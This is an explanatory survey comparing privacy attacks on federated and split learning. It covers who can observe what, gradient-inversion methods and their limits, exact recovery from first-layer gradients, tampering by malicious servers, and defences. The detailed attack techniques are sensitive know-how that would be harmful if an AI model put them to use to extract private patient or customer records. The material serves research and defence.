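# Privacy attacks on federated and split learning compared: attacker positions, assumptions and defences

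## How federated and split learning work and who can observe what

Federated learning and split learning are methods for training one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. The parties may be millions of phone owners, a dozen hospitals, or a bank and an online shop with customers in common. In federated learning, each party uses its own data to compute a change to the model, and a server combines the changes. In split learning, the data holder runs the model's first layers and a server runs the rest. In both methods, the raw records stay where they are, but the data holders must send out values computed from them, and those values can reveal information about the records.

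A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights to turn one list of numbers into another. A training program feeds in a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers (the labels) and expresses the error as one number, the loss. It then calculates how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

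A gradient depends, sometimes very directly, on the examples used to compute it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced federated learning at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), where they noted that if a model's input is a sparse list of the words in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They also pointed out that an update can never hold more information than the data behind it, and generally holds much less. Researchers have since debated how much less information updates hold.

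### One federated round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round in five steps. The server picks some of the available clients (a phone usually qualifies only when idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi). It sends them the current weights and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to compute an update. The server collects the updates and averages them. It then applies the average to the shared model, which goes out again in the next round. On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

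What the clients send depends on the algorithm. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient. Write $w_t$ for the shared weights at the start of round $t$, $F_k$ for the average loss over the $n_k$ examples on client $k$, $n$ for the number of examples on all participating clients together, and $\eta$ for the step size. Client $k$ sends $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, and the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k .$$

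In FedAvg, each client takes many steps before it reports. It makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ examples, which comes to $E n_k / B$ steps. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and five passes takes 60 steps. It ends up with its own weights $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server averages those:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} .$$

McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce communication, and it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It also changes what the server can learn from a client's update. The server knows $w_t$ and can subtract it from the weights a client returns. After one step on the full local dataset, the difference is the gradient times $-\eta$. After 60 steps, it is $-\eta$ times the sum of 60 gradients, nearly all computed at intermediate weights the server never received. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Federation Strikes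 Back*, count this as a privacy benefit of FedAvg, though it is a by-product of saving bandwidth and comes with no guarantee.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system for federated learning, already in production, in which phones encrypt and upload their training data instead of sending gradients. The gradients are computed in trusted execution environments, protected areas of server hardware that hide their contents from the operator and can prove to outsiders which program they are running. Attacks on a phone's gradient therefore don't apply to this design, and the risk moves to the hardware and the program it runs. In 2019, Avent and colleagues called uploading raw examples to such hardware "strongly dispreferred" to uploading gradients, because more would leak if the hardware's protection failed. The 2026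 paper acknowledges that current hardware of this kind has known limitations.

### Who the clients are and how the data divide

Researchers call training across phones and other personal devices cross-device, and training across institutions cross-silo. Avent and colleagues give typical sizes of up to ten billion clients for cross-device training and 2 to 100 for cross-silo. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and the system does not address it by an identifier. A hospital has a known identity and can take part in every round, so anyone who watches the traffic can collect a series of updates computed on the same records. A hospital's update also combines data from many patients, whereas a phone's usually concerns one person.

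Most large federated systems in use train across phones. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who build or use federated systems between organisations and found that adoption is still limited. Obstacles included privacy regulation and trust between the participating organisations.

The other big difference is how the data are divided among the parties. *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, presents all the data as one table, with a row for each person and a column for each attribute. Several banks working together to detect fraud each hold complete rows for their own customers, while a bank and a credit agency working together hold different columns about the same people. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and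 colleagues, 2019) named the first arrangement horizontal federated learning and the second vertical federated learning.

The round described above assumes horizontal data, where every client has all the columns and the labels and can compute a loss on its own. With vertical data, the columns are split between parties, so no party can compute the loss alone. They must first match up their records for each person and then exchange intermediate results for every example. In Yang and colleagues' case, a bank and an e-commerce company want to predict purchases. The bank knows income, spending and credit rating, and the company knows browsing and purchase history. Each ends up with only the part of the model for its own columns, so they must also cooperate on every later prediction. Often only one party has the labels. In this case it would be the company, which knows who bought what and may have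 good reason to keep that from the bank.

### One split-learning step

Otkrist Gupta and Ramesh Raskar published split learning in 2018, and both are authors of Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, which adapts it to hospitals. Suppose the client holds an image $x$ with label $y$. Its layers compute the activations $a = f(x; \theta_C)$, where $\theta_C$ stands for the client's weights, and the client sends $a$ across the cut layer. The server runs the remaining layers to get a prediction $\hat{y} = g(a; \theta_S)$ and compares it with the label to get the loss $\ell$. It then works backwards through its own layers until it reaches the cut, where it has $\partial \ell / \partial a$, the slope of the loss with respect to each activation. That is the only thing it sends back. The client completes the calculation with the chain rule,

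$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_C} = \left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta_C}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a},$$

and both sides adjust their weights. Neither needs to know the other's.

Split learning is attractive because the client does very little work. Vepakomma and colleagues report a comparison in which 100 clients trained an image classifier. Each client needed about 0.15 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning.

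A drawback of split learning is that activations belong to individual examples. A split-learning client sends separate activations for each record every time that record is used, whereas a federated client usually sends one update that combines many records. The split-learning client also keeps sending activations after training, because the finished model still runs in two halves. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes the risk as potentially more direct than in federated learning for this reason, and treats the position of the cut as a security setting. An early cut reduces the client's work but tends to leave the activations closer to the raw input.

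In the simplest version of split learning, the client also sends the server its labels. *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019) describes a U-shaped version that avoids this. The client runs the first layers and the server runs the middle ones. The server then returns its output to the client, which runs the last layers and computes the loss, so labels such as diagnoses never leave the hospital.

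Split learning also suits vertical data. In one of Vepakomma and colleagues' examples, a radiology centre and a pathology lab each run their own first layers on data from the same patients, and a server joins the two sets of activations and runs the remaining layers. If only the server holds the labels, the centre and the lab still receive a gradient for each patient that depends on that patient's label.

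With several clients, plain split learning runs as a relay in which one client trains at a time. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) adds federated averaging so that clients can train in parallel. All clients run their first layers at the same time and send their activations to a main server, which returns the gradients at the cut. The clients then send their updated layers to a separate "fed server", which averages them and returns the result. Neither server receives both the activations and the clients' weights, unless one company runs both servers or the two operators share their data.

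### Where an attacker can stand

Attackers here are people or organisations, so "a curious server" means whoever runs the server or has broken into it. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, describe an honest-but-curious server as one that follows the protocol but may store and analyse everything it receives. This fits an insider who can read the data but cannot deploy new code. A malicious server can also change what it sends. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, similarly distinguish between passive and active attacks in split learning. They write that passive attacks are harder to detect, while active ones give the attacker more control.

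| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker may alter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Federated: the shared model and every client's update. Split: the activations of every example, the server's own layers, and the labels if clients send them | Nothing |
| Malicious server | The same | Federated: the weights or architecture it sends to clients. Split: the gradients it returns |
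| Fellow client | Its own data, and the shared model in each round it joins | Nothing if honest-but-curious; its own updates if malicious |
| Party without labels | Its own columns and layers, and the gradient that comes back for each example | Nothing if honest-but-curious; its own layers and activations if malicious |
| User of the finished model | Predictions for inputs of its choice, or the weights themselves if the model runs on its device | Only its own queries |

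This is what each party can observe without any added protection. Accounts differ on what a client can observe about other clients. Zhao and colleagues consider clients who intercept the traffic between others and the server, while Avent and colleagues assume a client sees only the messages the server sends to it. The second assumption is weaker, and more plausible if the connections are encrypted. Even then, a client that joins two rounds in a row can subtract one version of the shared model from the next and remove its own share to get the combined contribution of all the other clients. If there are only two clients, this is the other client's individual contribution.

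One attacker can also hold several positions at once. Avent and colleagues consider an adversary who watches the server and controls a fraction of the clients.

### What an attacker may be after

Reconstruction means recovering the training data itself, such as a scan or a sentence. Reconstruction from a gradient is usually called gradient inversion. Researchers often score reconstructed images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is measured in decibels and rises as the copy gets closer to the original.

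Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example when the data come from an HIV clinic. Most evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would achieve 50% accuracy. But an average can hide a few badly exposed people, so Zhao and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, the share of members that an attack finds while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a thousand. An attack that finds 1% of members at that error rate correctly flags ten members for every non-member it wrongly flags, even though its overall accuracy may be close to chance.

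In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a trait of a client's data that isn't needed for the model's task. For a model that detects fractures, an attacker might want to know what share of a hospital's patients smoke. In label inference, the attacker tries to learn the labels that another party holds. If the label is a diagnosis or a purchase, it may be the most sensitive column in the dataset.

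Many attacks need auxiliary data, meaning data the attacker has from another source. Suppose a server receives activations computed from a hospital's chest X-rays, and its operator has a copy of the hospital's layers. The operator can run public chest X-rays through that copy and train another network to turn the resulting activations back into images. The operator can then apply this network to the hospital's activations. How well this works may depend on how closely the public X-rays resemble the private ones, so an attack that does well with auxiliary data from the victim's own dataset relies on an assumption that favours the attacker.

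### What the main protections promise

CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a guide from a UK government data ethics centre, distinguishes input privacy from output privacy, either of which a system can have without the other. Input privacy hides individual updates from whoever combines them, and output privacy limits what can be learned from the finished model.

Differential privacy is the main tool for output privacy. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

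$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta .$$

If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it can make an outcome up to about 2.7 times as likely, and at $\varepsilon = 10$, about 22,000 times as likely, which rules out very little. In practice, $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail, and the randomness comes from noise added during training.

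An epsilon means little unless the reader knows what unit of data the guarantee protects and who adds the noise. Avent and colleagues let $D$ and $D'$ differ by all the records of one client, which gives a stronger guarantee than the common choice of a single record. A client is usually a person when the devices are phones, but it is a whole institution when hospitals train together, so a guarantee for each patient needs its own definition. If the server adds the noise after receiving the updates, the guarantee protects against people who see the resulting model but not against the server's operator. If each client adds noise before sending anything, the guarantee also protects against the server, usually with a much larger loss of accuracy.

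Secure aggregation protects input privacy by hiding each client's update from the server, which sees only the sum of the updates. It does not hide the sum or the resulting model.

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them, so it can hide both the individual updates and their total from the server. But someone has to hold the decryption key, and if the server can get it, the server can read both.

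## A server that only watches: rebuilding images from one client's gradient

In federated learning with no added protection, the operator of an honest-but-curious server can use the shared weights to calculate the gradient that any image would produce. The operator can guess an image, compare its gradient with the client's, and keep adjusting the guess until the two gradients agree. Researchers call this gradient matching. Most experiments use FedSGD and small batches, which make the attack easier.

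### Guess, compare, adjust

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, set out the basic method. Let $g$ be the gradient the client sent and $w$ the weights it used. The attacker:

1. fills a dummy image $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ with random numbers;
2. runs them through the network and computes their gradient, $\nabla_w \ell(x', y'; w)$;
3. measures the squared distance between that gradient and $g$;
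4. calculates how the distance would change with each pixel and each label entry, shifts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it, and returns to step 2.

The attacker is therefore looking for

$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x',\, y'} \left\| \nabla_w \ell(x', y'; w) - g \right\|^2 .$$

In ordinary training the data stay fixed and the weights change. Here it is the other way round.

Step 4 takes the derivative of a gradient, so the network has to be smooth. Many image networks use ReLU, an activation function whose slope jumps at zero. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth one (the sigmoid), removed the steps that shrink the image between layers, and left the weights random and untrained. Under those conditions they recovered small images almost exactly, and some sentences too. The method worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64 by 64 pixels.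 Batches are harder partly because the order of the images doesn't affect the gradient, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good solutions.

Searching for the image and the label together often failed to converge. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can read a single image's label directly from the gradient. With the usual classification loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each class's score is the probability the network gave that class, minus one for the correct class. Only the correct class has a negative slope, so the attacker can identify it from the gradient of the last layer.

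Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, took the label $y$ as known and changed the comparison:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w \ell(x', y; w),\, g \rangle}{\|\nabla_w \ell(x', y; w)\|\, \|g\|} + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x') .$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. Geiping and colleagues reasoned that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network already handles an image, while its direction carries information about the image itself. The last term, total variation, penalises speckle by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is a simple image prior, meaning the attacker's knowledge of what pictures generally look like. Geiping and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the pixels.

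The change of optimiser mattered most. On a trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer version of a common image network, the full method reached a PSNR of 20.1 decibels. It reached 5.1 with the old optimiser, 15.1 with squared distance, and 19.9 without the smoothness term. The old method still did better on the small, smooth, untrained network from 2019, with 46 decibels to the new method's 18.

The new method could attack realistic networks. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, using gradients from a trained 152-layer ResNet. Some images leaked much more than others. A picture of two fish came through clearly, while one of a black swan hardly came through at all. When they averaged the gradients of 100 small images, only a few reconstructions were recognisable. They also let a client take 100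 local steps on one image before reporting, as in FedAvg, and found no loss of quality, though that network was untrained.

### What the early attacks took for granted

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, examined the code behind these results and found that it gave the attacker two helpful pieces of information.

A batch-normalisation layer rescales activations using their mean and variance. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch and keeps a running average for use afterwards. Geiping and colleagues' code assumed that the attacker received the private batch's own means and variances along with the gradient, but federated learning doesn't require clients to share them.

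The other was the labels. An attacker can read the label from the gradient of a single image, and extensions of this method work for a batch in which every label is different. If several images share a label, the attacker cannot use these methods to determine how many do. CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images that many of these studies use, has only ten classes, so any batch of 16 contains repeated labels.

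Huang and colleagues then withheld the batch statistics from the attacker. The attacker's best substitute was to normalise the guessed images with their own statistics and penalise any that strayed far from the finished model's running averages. They scored the results with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. Zero means identical, and higher scores mean less alike. For batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.49, and the score of the best reconstruction rose from 0.21 to 0.30. For batches of 32, the average rose only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48, but the score of the best reconstruction rose from 0.18 to 0.29. For a single ImageNet photograph, the attack no longer produced anything recognisable. Withholding the labels also made reconstructions worse.

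Huang and colleagues restored both of the attacker's advantages when they tested defences. Gradient pruning sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. MixUp trains on blends of several images, and the version of InstaHide they tested also flips the sign of random pixels in each blend.

| Defence | Model's test accuracy | Average LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.45 |
| Pruning 70% of entries | 93.0% | 0.48 |
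| Pruning 90% | 90.6% | 0.52 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.63 |
| MixUp, four images | 92.3% | 0.50 |
| InstaHide, four images | 90.0% | 0.69 |
| InstaHide with 90% pruning | 86.1% | 0.73 |

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues reported that pruning just over 20% of the gradient stopped their attack, and called compression a practical defence. Two years later, images were still recognisable after 90% pruning, and Huang and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 would need 99.9% pruning, which lowers accuracy by about ten points. Combining InstaHide with pruning worked better and lowered accuracy by about seven points. InstaHide also slows the attacker down, because the known way of undoing it starts by recovering the client's whole dataset. For a client with 5,000 images, they estimated that this would take about 930 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 minutes with no defence.

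### Training a network to do the inverting

Pruning sets most entries of the gradient to zero, and sign compression sends only a plus or minus for each entry. Both were attractive defences because they also save bandwidth. They hamper gradient matching because the attacker has to compare a guess's gradient with one that is missing most of its entries or all of its magnitudes, but what the client sends may still contain information about the image.

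Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, did without the search. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server with auxiliary data. For each auxiliary image, the server computes a gradient with the current shared model and applies the same defence $D$ that the clients use. This gives it as many pairs of defended gradient and original image as it has auxiliary data. It then trains a second network $h_\theta$ to turn one into the other. For a single image, the training goal is

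$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left\| h_\theta\big( D[\nabla_w \ell(x, y; w)] \big) - x \right\|^2 ,$$

where the average runs over the auxiliary data. A new defence simply changes the examples the inverter trains on. If the defended gradients still vary with the picture in some regular way, the inverter can learn the pattern. Even after 99% pruning, the attacker can see which 1% of the entries survived.

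Wu and colleagues used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as auxiliary data and attacked 1,000 of the test images. On LeNet, a small network, with one image per gradient, the mean squared error of Geiping and colleagues' method rose from 0.022 to 0.116 under sign compression and 0.138 under 99% pruning. Under the same defences, the inverter's error rose from 0.004 to only 0.014 and 0.029, respectively. With random noise added to the gradient, the inverter's error was 0.012, compared with 0.150 for gradient matching. Training the inverter took about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

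This is a lot of auxiliary data, and it comes from the same dataset as the victim's. The attack worked almost as well with 5,000 images, and even with 500 it beat gradient matching. The type of image mattered more than the number. When all the auxiliary images came from classes the victim didn't have, the inverter did very badly. Adding either 250 images from the victim's classes or artificial images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the wrong-class images was enough to fix this.

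The target networks had 15,000 and 270,000 weights, the images were tiny, and each gradient covered at most four of them. The results are therefore weak evidence of a threat to large models, but they are good evidence that a defence can be unsafe even if gradient matching fails against it.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, treat noise, pruning and similar defences as ways of replacing the client's gradient with an altered one. The altered gradient must differ enough from the true one to mislead an attacker but stay close enough to train the model. Their method adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, which keeps the angle between the true and altered gradients fixed. They report a better balance of privacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays. In introducing these tests, they name gradient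 matching and attacks based on image generators, but no inverter trained on the defended gradients.

### Three families of attack

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks into three families. Optimisation-based attacks are the gradient matching described above. Analytic attacks solve for the input with algebra, typically after a malicious server has tampered with the model. Generation-based attacks, such as Learning to Invert, use a second network to produce the image.

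Other generation-based attacks keep gradient matching but change what the attacker adjusts. The attacker can take a generator trained on similar pictures and search over its inputs. Every guess then looks like a plausible picture, but in Guo and colleagues' tests the results resembled the originals only in content. The attacker can instead adjust the generator's weights, which gave closer copies but worked only when the target network used sigmoid activations.

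Guo and colleagues consider optimisation-based attacks the most practical of the three, because they need no auxiliary data and no tampering, but found their results unsatisfactory. Reconstruction got worse with larger batches, higher resolution and deeper networks. A single image behind a 50-layer ResNet was harder to recover than a batch of 64 behind an 18-layer one. Trained networks were harder to attack than untrained ones, since training makes the gradients of different images more alike. Repeated labels had a similar effect. With two images of the same class in a batch, the cosine similarity between one image's gradient and the whole batch's was 0.74. With four it was 0.95, so the attacker could hardly tell the batch from one of its images. *Dealing Doubt*, a survey by Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), similarly judges passive attacks accurate on single images but hard to scale up.

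Guo and colleagues also found that FedAvg, with its many local steps, resists gradient matching. In the 100-step experiment from 2020, which seems to contradict this, the client took every step on the same image, whereas a real client works through many different batches.

### Does it work on current vision models?

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) is the fullest test of this attack. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated-learning software. The researchers assume an honest-but-curious server that sees each client's update separately, and they mostly give it the easiest case: one image, one local step and a known label.

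A failed reconstruction may only mean that the attack was poor, so Valadi and colleagues began by building a stronger one. Many earlier attacks use the running averages of the batch-normalisation layers, if clients share them, as a stand-in for the private batch's statistics. But the server sent out the previous averages itself, so it has the values from before and after the client's step. If $\mu_{t-1}$ and $\mu_t$ are the old and new running means and $\rho$ is the weight given to the new batch, then

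$$\mu_t = (1-\rho)\,\mu_{t-1} + \rho\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu_{\text{batch}} = \frac{\mu_t - (1-\rho)\,\mu_{t-1}}{\rho} .$$

With the usual $\rho = 0.1$, the batch mean is ten times the new running average minus nine times the old one. Nearly the same calculation gives the batch variance. So if clients share their running averages and take a single step, the server can calculate the statistics that Huang and colleagues objected to handing over.

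The attacker then favours guesses whose activations have those statistics. On batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, this raised structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) from 0.030 to 0.054. If clients keep their averages private, the attacker can estimate the statistics from other images, which gave an SSIM of 0.040. All these scores are very low, and the authors judged whether an attack had worked partly by looking at the pictures.

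They also built a diagnostic, the feasibility probe, for someone who has the true image and wants to know how exposed it is. It follows a straight path from random noise $x_0$ to the true image $x^*$,

$$x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x_0 + \alpha\,x^* .$$

At points along the path, the probe checks whether a step towards the true image or one of ten random steps of the same length lowers the gradient-matching distance most. The score $\nu$ is the share of cases in which a random step does. When $\nu$ is near 0, the gradient points clearly towards the image, but when it is near 1, an attacker starting from noise has no useful direction to follow. The probe takes about 4,000 passes through the network, roughly a tenth of the computation of one attack.

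The results depended heavily on whether the client computed its update in training mode, where batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics, or in inference mode, where it uses fixed averages. Clients normally use training mode. The table covers two versions of ResNet-18, three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR) and five more recent image classifiers. A dash means Valadi and colleagues report no result.

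| Model and images | Training mode | Inference mode |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution (CIFAR-10) | Recovered | – |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution (CIFAR-10) | Failed | Recovered |
| YOLOv8-nano (street and household scenes from COCO) | Failed | Faint structure |
| RetinaNet (COCO) | Failed | Failed |
| DETR (COCO) | Failed | Failed (the two modes are the same) |
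| Swin-T, one image (ImageNet) | Partly recovered | – |
| Swin-T, two images (ImageNet) | Failed | – |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Failed | – |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to CIFAR-10 | Recovered | – |
| ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16, adapted to CIFAR-10 | Failed | – |

The two ResNets have the same depth, width and capacity, and differ only in the order of operations inside each block. Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalising with the current input's statistics hinders the attacker because it makes the gradient depend in a more complex way on the image being rebuilt. RetinaNet also resisted when its statistics were fixed, so this can't be the whole explanation.

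The probe mostly agreed with the attacks on detectors. In training mode, $\nu$ was 0.97 for YOLOv8-nano, 0.88 for RetinaNet and 0.91 for DETR. In inference mode, it fell to 0.00 for YOLOv8-nano, the one detector the researchers could attack, and to 0.68 for RetinaNet. The YOLOv8-nano attack worked only with extra numerical precision, because the matching distance changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path. At ordinary precision, a tester could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

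A low $\nu$ did not guarantee that the attack would succeed, though. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 scored 0.09 and ConvNeXt-T 0.01, yet both resisted the attack. To find out why, Valadi and colleagues started the attack from the true image mixed with varying amounts of noise. Swin-T and SwinV2-T gave accurate reconstructions from any starting point. For ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-T and MaxViT-T, the reconstruction was only about as accurate as the starting image. The researchers suggest that many different images match the gradient almost equally well in these models, so a better search would not help.

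They conclude that gradient matching is unlikely to rebuild images from modern, performance-optimised vision models, even with one image per update. The evidence is fairly strong for the attack they tested, because they tuned it at length and, for ImageNet, ran it 30 times on each model. But they used only one target image per setting, and they chose the ImageNet picture because it leaked well from Swin-T, so another picture might have leaked more from the other models. The probe doesn't help at ImageNet resolution, where it gave $\nu = 0$ even for models that resisted the attack.

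The conclusion applies to an honest server and to images, and it leaves out learned priors (knowledge about images that a network has gained from other data). Yet Valadi and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used such priors, GradViT, which drew on a pretrained network's statistics to rebuild 224-by-224 images from the gradients of vision transformers, the group of models that includes ViT-B/16. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) sets up an attack on fine-tuned vision transformers that searches the outputs of a generator trained on public images. A server's operator may have no images resembling a hospital's scans but can easily get public photographs.

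These failures are also weak evidence for Valadi and colleagues' conclusion that the gradients contain too little information. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports an algebraic attack by a passive observer that recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images. A batch that gradient matching cannot reconstruct may therefore still be exposed to another method.

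Hospitals have a more specific reason for caution. Valadi and colleagues note that medical-imaging projects often use small networks, low resolution and normalisation before each convolution, features shared by the models they managed to attack. They say their conclusions should not be applied to such projects.

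## Exact recovery from the first layer, with and without a tampered model

If a network begins with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives the whole input, the server can often calculate the input exactly instead of searching for an image whose gradient fits, as gradient matching does. Networks for tables of numbers, such as patient or bank records, commonly begin this way. Most image networks begin instead with convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives only a small patch of the image.

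### How one neuron can give an input away

Each neuron $j$ in the first layer has a list of weights $w_j$ and a bias $b_j$. For an input $x$, it computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ and then applies ReLU. If $z_j$ is positive, the neuron "fires" and outputs $z_j$. Otherwise, it outputs zero.

Let $c_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$ be the neuron's sensitivity, the rate at which the loss changes with $z_j$. It is zero if the neuron doesn't fire. Changing a weight changes $z_j$ in proportion to the matching entry of $x$, while changing the bias changes $z_j$ by the same amount. The chain rule therefore gives

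$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = c_j\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j .$$

The server receives both gradients but doesn't know $c_j$. When it divides the first by the second, $c_j$ cancels and the result is $x$.

For a batch, the client adds up the contributions of all its inputs. If $A_j$ is the set of inputs for which neuron $j$ fires, the server sees

$$G_j = \sum_{i \in A_j} c_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad h_j = \sum_{i \in A_j} c_{ij},$$

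where each $c_{ij}$ already includes the division by the batch size. If only one input makes the neuron fire, each sum has a single term and $G_j / h_j$ equals that input, however large the rest of the batch is. If several do, the ratio is a blend of them.

Suppose a batch contains the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3). Neuron A fires only for the first, with sensitivity 0.5. Neuron B fires for both, with sensitivities 0.2 and 0.4. The client sends:

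- for A, a weight gradient of 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5;
- for B, a weight gradient of 0.2 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 3) = (0.8, 1.4) and a bias gradient of 0.6.

A's ratio is (2, 1), the first input. B's ratio is about (1.33, 2.33), which matches neither input. But the server can now subtract the first input's share from B's gradients, taking 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2) from the weight gradient and 0.2 from the bias gradient. That leaves (0.4, 1.2) and 0.4, whose ratio is (1, 3), the second input.

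The client never sends the 0.2, but the server can calculate it. The server knows the network's weights and has just recovered the first input, so it is missing only that input's label. It can try each possible label and keep the one that gives a bias gradient of 0.5 at neuron A.

### Tampering that isolates more inputs

If every neuron fired for a random half of the inputs, the chance that a given neuron fired for exactly one input in a batch of 100 would be about one in $10^{28}$. In practice some neurons fire much more rarely than others, so this does happen, and a malicious server can make it common.

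In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) tampered with the first layer by setting "trap weights". Half of each neuron's weights are negative and half are positive, in random positions, with the negative ones slightly larger in magnitude. For an ordinary image, the weighted sum is below zero and the neuron doesn't fire. It fires only for an image that is bright where the weights are positive. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered about half of the images in a batch of 100. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cutting Through Privacy* that the attacker needs some representative data to tune the weights.

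*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) instead inserts an extra fully connected layer into the model. All the layer's neurons have the same weights, so they measure the same quantity, such as average brightness, but their biases give them different thresholds. Suppose one neuron fires for images above brightness 0.50 and the next for images above 0.51. The server subtracts the second neuron's gradients from the first's, which leaves only the contribution of images between the two thresholds. If there is just one such image, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it. For the subtraction to work, the server must also set the next layer's weights so that an image has the same sensitivity at both neurons. It also needs to know roughly how brightness varies in the client's data, or too many images will fall between the same two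 thresholds. In an attack on 64 CIFAR-10 images with 300 thresholds, such collisions could turn a reconstruction grey.

### A geometric limit

Trap weights cannot isolate some inputs, however they are tuned. Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per column or pixel. A flat surface, called a hyperplane, separates the points for which a neuron fires from the rest. It can cut one point off from all the others only if that point is a corner of the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every point. If three points lie on a line, for example, no hyperplane can separate the middle one from both of its neighbours.

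Diana and colleagues used this to bound how many inputs such attacks can recover from a single gradient. For $n$ points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, the expected number of corners grows no faster than $n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$. For a cube the bound is $(\log n)^{d-1}$, and for a normal distribution $(\log n)^{(d-1)/2}$. With three columns of data, the first bound grows as the square root of $n$. Going from 100 records to 10,000 multiplies that bound by ten, so the share of records it allows an attacker to recover falls to a tenth of what it was. The limit matters much less for photographs, which have many thousands of dimensions. The bounds don't cover Fowl and colleagues' attack, which uses two boundaries at a time.

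Diana and colleagues overcame the limit by attacking over many rounds. The server keeps changing the biases, which moves the boundaries across the client's data, and checks where the gradient changes. With 1,000 neurons, this recovered whole ImageNet batches in ten rounds and nearly all of 4,096 records of smartphone motion data in 50. The attack requires the same client to return a gradient on the same data every round, so it suits hospitals much better than phones.

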